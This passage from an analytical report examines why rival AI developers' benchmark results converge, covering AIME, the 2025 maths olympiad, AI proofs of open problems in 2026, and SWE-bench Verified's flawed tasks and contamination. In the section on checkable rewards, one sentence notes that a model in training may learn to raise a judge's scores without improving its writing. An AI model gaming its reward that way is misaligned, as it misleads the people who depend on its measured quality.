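Benchmarks could also influence academic research if academics work on whatever the leaderboards measure. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they use rankings of language models. They recruited five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers through the University of Waterloo in Canada and participants' contacts.

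Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about such leaderboards. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and other people they trusted, and one put the share at 90%. The rankings may still influence them indirectly, since a colleague who recommends a model may have looked at a leaderboard first. Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight distrusted the rankings but used them as a rough guide, yet one participant had never checked a leaderboard.

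The pressure to keep up with the leaders varied by field. All three researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best existing models. One participant said reviewers had asked why a paper did not use a larger model, which a university budget could not cover. Researchers in human-computer interaction, or in computer systems and privacy, reported no such demand. In privacy research, for example, a formal proof counts for more than a benchmark score.

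These are examples rather than estimates, because each field had only one to three participants. None of them was deciding what a commercial laboratory should build. The examples suggest that leaderboards influence research mainly where reviewers ask for the comparison. Even there, leaderboards do not always push researchers towards the same work. One of the language researchers looked for subjects that the leaderboards covered badly, because "novel research comes from small areas they're not doing well".

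## Mathematics: from school competitions to open problems

In September 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve about one in ten problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. By December 2025, a newer OpenAI model had solved every problem in the 2025 papers. The leading companies then turned to open research problems, and on two occasions in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of the same major result almost simultaneously. Shared targets are one possible explanation, along with shared training methods, models of about equal ability, and rumour.

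### How quickly rivals matched o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published on 12 September, introduced o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI tested it on AIME because models already scored so high on two older sets of problems, MATH and GSM8K, that the results no longer distinguished between them.

With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME 2024 and o1 scored 74.4%. When o1 made 64 attempts and gave its most frequent answer, the score rose to 83.3%. It reached 93% when a separate scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Comparisons between developers therefore have to hold the number of attempts fixed, and the headline figures in rivals' launch announcements and papers did not always do so:

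| Announced | Model | Developer | AIME year | One attempt | Many attempts combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sept 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 2024 | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| 20 Jan 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 79.8% | |
| 20 Jan 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 2024 | 77.5% | |
| 21 Jan 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 2024 | 73.3% | |
| 19 Feb 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 2025 | | 93.3% |
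| 24 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 2024 | 61.3% | 80.0% |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 2024 | 92.0% | |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2025 | 94.6% | |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 2025 | 100% | |

DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese company, both took 130 days to match o1's single-attempt score of 74.4%, and Google took 194. With a threshold of 70%, Google's delay drops to 131 days because its smaller January model counts. At 60%, Anthropic also qualifies, after 165 days. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a score near 74% has a standard error of about eight points, and the difference between 73.3% and 74.4% is meaningless. The reliable finding is that four followers passed 60% within five weeks of one another.

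That is a synchronized gain, though the developers that followed were matching an old result. OpenAI had announced o3, a successor to o1, on 20 December 2024 and reported a score of 96.7% on the same problems. Ninety-five days later, Google passed 90%.

The delays also depend on which event they are measured from. In September 2024 customers could use o1-preview, which scored 44.6%, and the smaller o1-mini, which scored 70.0%, but not o1. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, 46 days before DeepSeek released R1.

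### Training on answers that a program can check

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark an attempt by comparing two numbers. This makes such problems convenient for reinforcement learning, because a developer can run millions of attempts without paying anyone to read them. Essays are harder to use, because the judge has to be a person or another model, and the model in training may learn to get higher scores from the judge without writing better.

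DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation, can train a model using only whether each answer is right or wrong. The model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The training program then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and decades of school competitions supply thousands, graded from easy to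 very hard.

The training improved o1 much more in some subjects than in others. On GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI reported these scores with one attempt per question:

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 82% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 41% |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 20% |

The test has few biology questions, so the last row is imprecise, but the order is consistent with training that mainly improved long chains of calculation. In blind comparisons, people also preferred o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's by a wide margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer them for some writing tasks. Even a rival that had never looked at an AIME score would probably get a model with similar strengths and weaknesses if it adopted the same kind of training.

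DeepSeek made its method easy to adopt by explaining it in a January 2025 paper and letting anyone download the model. One version, R1-Zero, learned from rewards alone, without worked examples of reasoning, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Developers who read the paper knew which rewards to use and roughly what improvement to expect. Research methods converged as they had in the ImageNet years, this time through a published recipe and without a contest organiser.

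However, the R1 paper can't explain how the first companies followed o1. Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1, with its own account of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so neither company could have learned from the other's paper. Both had four months to study o1. OpenAI withheld the training details and hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. But its announcement said that o1 was trained with reinforcement learning, and showed accuracy rising with both more training and more time to think. Floris van Doorn opened an online discussion on the day of the announcement, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024). Seven minutes later, the researcher Jason Rute pointed out that the approach resembled known methods for proving theorems by computer, which combine search with reinforcement learning.

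AIME probably mattered mainly because it showed rivals how large the improvement was. They would have noticed anyway, since o1 also raised OpenAI's rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 808 to 1,673. The tests best suited to the new method were saturated first. Greg Burnham, who runs benchmarking at Epoch AI, recalls that some supposedly hard mathematics tests were saturated as soon as o1 came out, while GPQA was not saturated until the winter of 2025.

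### The olympiad of July 2025

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad must write proofs, which a program cannot mark by comparing numbers. They get six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each, and graders award up to seven points per problem, for a maximum of 42. In 2024, systems from Google DeepMind earned 28 points, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof, and some solutions took days of computation.

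A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind both scored 35 points, enough for gold. Simon Willison noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6. Their models worked in ordinary language. Dawn reported that five human contestants got full marks.

Google entered officially. The olympiad's graders marked its solutions, and the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI did not enter. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the company decided to try the problems after seeing how well its model did on related tasks. GDN Online reported that three former olympiad medallists graded the answers for OpenAI. OpenAI said that its model had the same time as the students and no tools or internet access.

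OpenAI also announced its result first, in a post by its researcher Alexander Wei on 19 July. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* places the post just after the closing ceremony and before the students' party. Google waited until 21 July. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the organisers had asked companies to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their applause.

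Less is known about the methods. OpenAI described its model as experimental, general-purpose and not built for the olympiad. Google used a version of Gemini with Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google had also given the model a collection of good solutions and general hints for olympiad problems. *AIs score top marks in mathematics* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that some mathematicians were cautious because the companies had disclosed so little about how the models worked.

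The matching scores are not very striking. The sixth problem is meant to be the hardest, so two models that each solve five will usually solve the same five, and full marks on five problems always make 35 points. The timing is also weak evidence that the two companies reached gold standard at about the same time, because the olympiad takes place only once a year. If one company's model had reached it in August 2024 and the other's in July 2025, both would still have announced it in the same week. The result does establish that both companies went from below gold to gold within the same twelve months. OpenAI's late decision to try the problems also suggests that its model, at least, had the ability before the company made the olympiad a target.

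### Problems that nobody has solved

By then, school problems were becoming too easy to measure progress. In November 2024, Epoch AI had released FrontierMath, a set of new and much harder problems that still had checkable answers. Leading models initially solved fewer than 2% of them. A month later, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems, while its rivals could not.

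A later set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of questions that no one has answered. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) says that the problems have a reasonable chance of requiring what people would recognise as new ideas. Each contributor writes a program to check proposed solutions. Burnham says that the bottleneck is thinking of suitable problems, because few unsolved questions are both interesting and checkable by a program.

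The most famous open problems mostly ask for a proof, and Lean can now check those too, once someone has confirmed that the Lean statement matches the conjecture. This turns even a century-old conjecture into a pass-or-fail task. These problems have no leaderboard, but mathematicians know which ones are still open.

A problem's fame influences whether AI laboratories try it. Anthropic says that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all failed. When Sumner told it to try again, about 60 copies of the model worked for a day and a half and reached a partial result. Scientific American reports that companies have also been searching the literature for less famous problems that their models can solve, and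 that many of these turn out to be easier than their reputation suggests.

### A rumour about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which was whether solutions to these equations in three dimensions can break down in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that they can.

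Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of how the work began. The company's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and on 1 September it set a new internal model to work on the remaining ones. The Next Web reported that about 10,000 agents reached the proof in some 88 hours, at a cost that OpenAI put in the millions of dollars.

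The night before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had reported a similar breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Specialists regard that result as a step towards Navier–Stokes. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster said the two had made significant progress in August and alleged that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI before they could publish.

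The two accounts disagree about how much OpenAI had heard. The difference matters because a rival that hears famous problems are being solved learns only that an attempt is worth the money, while hearing the method would save it much of the work. Even in OpenAI's account, the near-tie was not a coincidence, because OpenAI started when it did in response to a rumour and took its target from a published list of famous problems.

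### Two refutations of one hypothesis

The next near-tie concerned 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in which the task is to decide whether a formula with *n* true-or-false variables can be made true. Trying every combination of values takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* greater than zero, so the minimum work grows exponentially with the number of variables.

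On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had found a faster method. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity, gives its running time as roughly 2 to the power of *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), up to a constant in the exponent. That exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of *n*, so the exponential time hypothesis is false. Anthropic followed with its own refutation by the next day, when the Russian science magazine N+1 reported that the two companies had reached the result independently (Samoilova, 2026, *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*).

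Even if the two companies worked independently, a rumour that a rival was close to a refutation could have prompted either of them to try the problem, as rumours had prompted OpenAI in September.

Commercial demand does not explain why both companies worked on this problem. Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that OpenAI's best algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The result matters for theory, because researchers had derived many other results from the hypothesis. The problem is therefore a purer case of a common target than AIME or coding, where customers want the underlying skill.

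Developers also had a more recent reason to try. On 6 October, OpenAI had released proofs on hundreds of open problems, many in theoretical computer science, which showed every rival that current models could prove results in the field. The two refutations came out about three weeks later. The refutation was not far beyond what people could prove once someone had found it, and by 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof.

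### Two proofs in one evening

The VP versus VNP problem compares two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables too, the two formulas differ only in their signs. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for large tables, but the best known method for the permanent takes about 2ⁿ steps for a table with *n* rows. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method built from additions and multiplications could compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. This is an algebraic analogue of the more famous question of whether P equals NP, which is still open.

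Xinzhiyuan's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the times when the two companies' proofs appeared online. Anthropic's went up at 5.43 a.m. Beijing time on 24 November, the afternoon of the 23rd in the United States, and OpenAI's followed 3 hours and 47 minutes later.

Anthropic credits an internal research version of Claude with the proof, the paper and the Lean code, and the paper names no human author. The paper is 70 pages long and the Lean code is 73,000 lines, compared with about 440,000 lines for OpenAI's proof. Scott Aaronson (2026) compares the two results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Leaving aside constants, Anthropic showed that the permanent needs at least about exp((log *n*)^(4/3)) steps, and OpenAI showed that it needs at least about exp((log *n*)^(5/4)). Both bounds can be written as *n* raised to a power that grows slowly as *n* increases.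 When the base-2 logarithm of *n* is 4,096, the power is 16 in Anthropic's result and 8 in OpenAI's.

Aaronson, a complexity theorist, thought on a first reading that the techniques looked similar. Both proofs use a kind of compression and finish with diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

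OpenAI is very unlikely to have produced its proof in response to Anthropic's. The Navier–Stokes proof had taken 10,000 agents more than three days, and a company that copied Anthropic's argument would presumably have copied the stronger bound as well. OpenAI must have had most of its proof already. The public record does not show whether either company had heard that the other was close.

A gap of less than four hours is also too small to put down to chance. Suppose two laboratories work separately and each is equally likely to finish at any moment in a 90-day period. The chance that they finish within ten days of each other is 1 − (80/90)², or 21%. For 3 hours and 47 minutes, it is about 0.4%. October's refutations came out within about a day of each other, which has about a 2% chance under the same assumptions, so that gap needs explaining too.

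The simplest explanation is that companies choose when to publish. A laboratory with a finished proof may spend days checking it and improving the text, but if a rival publishes first, it has a strong reason to release what it has that evening. The same may have happened in October with the roles reversed, since Anthropic published within about a day of OpenAI's announcement. The hours between two releases may therefore reflect how fast the companies react to each other, and the discoveries may have been weeks apart.

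### Results that only one laboratory reached

These ties are easy to remember, so they need to be set against the results without one. The best-known results of 2026 include:

| Problem | Solved by | Month |
|---|---|---|
| A conjecture of Paul Erdős | OpenAI | May |
| Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI | September |
| Unique games conjecture | OpenAI | October |
| Matrix multiplication, exponent at most 2.25 | OpenAI | October |
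| Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI and Anthropic | October |
| Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic | November |
| VP versus VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI | November |
| Matrix multiplication, exponent at least 2.25 | OpenAI | November |

Two of the eight were ties. The proportion of ties is far lower among less famous problems. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in OpenAI's release of 6 October. OpenAI's models solved fewer than 10% of the problems they were given, so the company must have tried more than 3,700. In August it had published ten other results, each for under $2,000 of computing at list prices, though Willison noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) that the company did not say how many attempts had failed. With so many results, some will share a date by coincidence. On the day of the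 two VP versus VNP proofs, three academics posted a solution to a decades-old problem about networks. The solution's main ideas came from OpenAI's publicly available GPT-6.2 Astra.

However, the count of ties is probably too low. A second proof of an obscure result brings little credit, so a laboratory two weeks from the same answer would probably drop the work once its rival published. Releasing a proof even a day late is worthwhile only for the most famous problems.

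Publications are also a poor guide to who is ahead. On 21 October, Fortnow wrote in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Claude was perhaps not as good at proving theorems as OpenAI's unreleased model but better at writing them up. Within a week, Anthropic published its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Ties depend on both common ability and common targets. Suppose two laboratories can solve the same 1,000 of 10,000 open problems, and each has time to try 500. If they choose at random, they will both try about 25 of the same problems and both solve two or three of them. If they both start with the 500 most famous, and fame is unrelated to difficulty, they will both solve about 50. The increase comes from the shared list, since their ability hasn't changed. But if one laboratory's model were much weaker, the shared list would produce hardly any ties.

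Near-simultaneous proofs are therefore good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic had models of similar ability in the autumn of 2026 and were trying some of the same problems. They are much weaker evidence that the shared problems made the models similar. A developer can try a model on VP versus VNP without training it for that problem, and a general improvement in proving theorems would bring many such problems within reach at once. Two models that improve steadily will also pass any given level of difficulty at around the same time, without a sudden jump by either.

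Matrix multiplication comes closest to a research problem with a leaderboard. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^ω steps, and researchers have competed for decades to lower the exponent ω. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts the latest results from two competing AI developers. In August, Google DeepMind brought the exponent below 2.37117. In October, OpenAI lowered it to 2.25, which means about five times fewer steps for tables with a million rows, ignoring constant factors. In November, OpenAI proved that no further reduction was possible.

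## Agentic coding: the rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In agentic coding, a model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. This skill is commercially valuable because many customers pay for working software. The most widely reported test of it in 2025 was SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI put the benchmark together in August 2024, and competitors soon adopted it. In February 2026, OpenAI asked them to stop reporting their scores on it.

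### How one task works

*SWE-bench* (2023), by Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, introduced the original benchmark, which has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. Each task is based on a reported fault, or issue, that a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and a copy of the project's files (its repository) from just before the fix, and has to repair the code.

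One task comes from SymPy, a software library for algebra. A user had found that a function called kernS crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x−1). After the model submits its change, the grader runs a test that gives the function the same expression and checks the result. The old code failed this test, so a pass should mean the bug is fixed. The grader also reruns tests that the old code passed, in case the change has broken something else. The change must pass all of these tests, which are hidden from the model.

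The best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

### Adopting a competitor's test

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous abilities, including a model's ability to act on its own. Impossible tasks would make a model look less capable than it was, which is the wrong way to err in a safety test. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one such task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had complained that the software ignored one of its settings. The hidden test accepted a repair only if it displayed a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers had chosen in a discussion the model could not see.

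OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the tasks, with three people reviewing each. It discarded any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw, which removed 68.3% of them, and published 500 of the rest on 13 August 2024. Its GPT-4o model solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 tasks would take a programmer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

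Anthropic soon reported that an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 49%, beating the previous best of 45%. It said the test was popular partly because its tasks came from real projects rather than competitions or job interviews, and partly because scores still had room to rise. In 2025, Google DeepMind also included the test in a table comparing its own results with its rivals'.

Competitors apparently did not mind that OpenAI had chosen the tasks. OpenAI chose them with the original SWE-bench researchers, and anyone could download them, so it had much less of an advantage than on FrontierMath, where it alone could see most of the problems.

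### Close scores and close launch dates

These are the main scores that the three companies announced:

| Announced | Model | Developer | Score | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 33.2% | Best of several public scaffolds |
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | Anthropic | 49% | Two simple tools |
| 20 Dec 2024 | o3 (preview) | OpenAI | 71.7% | Model not yet on sale |
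| 24 Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 62.3% | 70.3% with a more elaborate scaffold, on a subset |
| 5 Aug 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 74.5% | All 500 tasks |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 74.9% | 477 tasks, added instructions |
| 29 Sept 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 77.2% | Average of ten runs, added instructions |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 76.2% | One attempt per task |
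| 19 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 77.9% | All 500 tasks, highest effort setting |
| 24 Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 80.9% | |

Developers did not always run the same number of tasks. Towards AI gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score as 62.3%, while Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* gives 63.7%. Anthropic used only 489 tasks for this model, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Since 63.7% of 489 tasks is the same number as 62.3% of 500, the two figures probably describe the same result.

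The same problem affects the pair from August 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) counts all 500 tasks, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) omits 23 that did not run reliably on the company's computers. GPT-5 would have scored about 71% if it had failed all 23 and about 76% if it had solved them all. Opus 4.1's 74.5% is between those scores, so the announcements do not show which model was ahead.

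A different setup can also change a single model's score by several points. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the main figure is 77.2%. It rises to 78.2% when the model can process more text at once, and to 82.0% when it makes several attempts at each task and a second model picks the best. That 4.8-point range is slightly wider than the 4.7 points between the three models launched in November. When Epoch AI ran the test itself, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73% and Sonnet 4.5 71%, the reverse of their order in the companies' own figures.

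Chance also affects scores. A score of around 77% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so two such scores have to differ by more than about 5.2 points to be significantly different at the usual 95% level. Comparing two models task by task is more precise, because it ignores tasks that both solve or both fail. If *d* is the number of tasks that only one of them solves, their totals have to differ by more than about 1.96√*d* tasks. For *d* = 50 that is 14 tasks, or 2.8 points, and for *d* = 100 it is 3.9 points.

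GPT-5's lead of 0.4 points in August, or two tasks, is well within chance by either method. So is the gap of 1.7 points between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Opus 4.5's lead of 4.7 points over Gemini 3 Pro misses the first threshold but would pass the second if the two models differed on fewer than about 140 tasks. Readers cannot check how many tasks they differed on, because the announcements give only total scores.

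The launch dates are easier to explain than the scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic prepares for GPT-5 by releasing its upgraded Claude Opus 4.1 model* presents the August release as a response to OpenAI's upcoming GPT-5. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1*, called the release a surprise and its improvements very small. Anthropic promised "substantially larger improvements" within weeks, so it might well have waited unless it wanted to release a model before its competitor did.

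The evidence that developers timed their November launches in response to each other is mixed. OpenAI seems to have chosen its date deliberately, launching GPT-5.1-Codex-Max one day after Gemini 3 Pro. But Opus 4.5's version label in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* is dated 1 November, 17 days before Google's launch. If the label records when Anthropic finished the model, the company could not have been reacting to Gemini's results. The launch also fits Anthropic's own release schedule, since Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 came out 55 and 56 days apart.

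A company can move a launch by days or weeks, but it cannot produce a new skill that quickly. OpenAI's best score rose from 33% to 75% in the year to August 2025, and Anthropic's rose from 49% to 75% in somewhat less time. Google reached that level later, and its previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 59.6% in Google's comparison table for Gemini 3 (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025). By 18 November all three companies had scored above 75%, only 50 days after Anthropic became the first to do so. This is a synchronized gain, although the choice of threshold matters, because OpenAI had announced a score above 70% eleven months before Google did.

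Google's table also shows how little a tie on one test may mean. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were within one point of each other on SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, Gemini scored 54.2%, GPT-5.1 47.6% and Claude 42.8%. The differences were larger still on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems with chess-style ratings, where Gemini was rated 2,439, GPT-5.1 2,243 and Claude 1,418. Google chose which tests to include and had an interest in those it won, but the three models clearly differed in programming ability.

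Rival developers' models might tie only on SWE-bench Verified because the developers had all trained hardest for it, or because the test had stopped measuring differences between the models.

### What OpenAI found in its own benchmark

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) begins with the slowdown in scores. The record score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

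The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was a test that required the repair to be made in one particular way. For a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the test required a new function named get\_annotation. The task description never mentioned that name, so a correct repair that used a different one would fail. In another 18.8%, the test covered more than the description did. For example, a programmer had fixed three related faults in SymPy together, and the test checked all three, but the model received the report of only one.

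By this count, about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, were flawed. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. The true number of flawed tasks may be higher because OpenAI did not review the 362 tasks that o3 usually solved, though flaws that cause correct fixes to be rejected should be rarer among them.

If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The leading models were already close to that. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reports 80.9% for Opus 4.5, and Codesota's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists Google's next model at 80.6% in February 2026. Opus 4.6 scored only 0.52 points higher than Opus 4.5, according to Keenable.

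A ceiling like this makes competing models look more alike than they are. If one model fails 4% of the 418 sound tasks and another fails 8%, the second makes twice as many mistakes. On the full benchmark, however, they score 80.3% and 76.9%, so the second appears to fail only about 17% more often, and the difference between the scores may not be statistically significant.

The ceiling was not absolute, because models sometimes had information about what the hidden tests required. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the test required a setting called edit\_only that the task description did not mention. The model's written reasoning noted that Django, the web software the task involved, had introduced the setting in about version 4.1, which suggests that the release notes were in its training data.

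OpenAI then looked for contamination in its rivals' models as well as its own. It gave GPT-5 the description, solution and tests for each task, and 15 turns of conversation to draw that information out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A separate model checked that GPT-5's questions did not reveal too much. All three target models reproduced details of some tasks. Claude quoted a programmer's comment from one of the original files word for word, and Gemini gave details of a task's description and fix when the prompt identified the task only by its number. OpenAI published examples rather than rates, so readers cannot tell whether one developer benefited more than another.

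None of this requires cheating, because the projects are public and all the developers train on public code. Shared contamination also brings scores closer together. If two models have memorised the repairs for a share *c* of the tasks, and can solve shares *a* and *b* of the rest, the gap between their scores is (1 − *c*)(*a* − *b*). Models that can repair 90% and 70% of unfamiliar faults would score 95% and 85% if both had memorised half the answers, which would reduce the gap from 20 points to 10. If only the weaker model had memorised them, it would score 85% against the stronger model's 90%.

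OpenAI had some incentive to discredit a test on which Anthropic held the record. Still, its examples are specific enough for others to check, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Code that passes the tests may also fall short of what a project would accept. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review models' repairs for 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers would have rejected many repairs that the automatic grader had passed. Two models with the same score can therefore differ greatly in how often a project would accept their code.

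### The recommended replacement

In the same February announcement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the test has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The center switched its own dashboard to the test. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory.

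OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the company audited the recommended benchmark as well, because the best score on its public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents that could run the code then examined them, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 to be broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

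If all the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%. The leading model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of them. Lenient tests may account for much of this. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main fault the engineers chose most often was weak tests, which let incomplete repairs pass. Such tests can narrow the gap between competitors by giving weaker models credit they don't deserve. Overly strict tests can also narrow it, by rejecting correct repairs from good models.

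### Customers as a common target

Developers would have had good reason to work on coding even without a benchmark. In February 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* said the company had "optimized somewhat less for math and computer science competition problems" and more for the work businesses wanted done. Anthropic launched Claude Code, its first agentic coding product, at the same time. It also said its Sonnet models had been programmers' preferred choice since June 2024, two months before SWE-bench Verified existed.

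OpenAI trained GPT-5 on real coding tasks with the help of start-ups and larger companies, and tuned it for products such as Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Google launched its own coding product, Antigravity, on the same day as Gemini 3. *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) also lists Cursor and GitHub among the services that offer the model.

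The three developers were therefore selling to some of the same companies. Cursor praised Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 as the best model for real coding work and GPT-5 in August as the smartest it had used. Such customers run their own tests and can switch suppliers when a better model appears. If several of them complain to every developer about the same weakness, the developers may all fix it at about the same time, even without a public leaderboard.

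AI companies are also large users of their own coding tools. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reports that 95% of the company's engineers used Codex every week and that they submitted about 70% more code changes than before they adopted it. A company whose engineers gain that much would want a better coding model regardless of its benchmark rank.

Scores on other tests offer some support for this explanation. A developer that trained narrowly for SWE-bench Verified should improve mostly on that test, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max outscored GPT-5.1-Codex by 4.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, 5.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 13.6 on SWE-Lancer, which consists of freelance programming jobs. The comparison is only suggestive, because the newer model also ran at a higher effort setting and SWE-bench Verified had less room for improvement.

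Models kept improving after the benchmark lost its value. Epoch AI lists METR's estimates of the longest software tasks a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. The estimate is 3 hours 44 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro and 17 hours 25 minutes for the best model since then.

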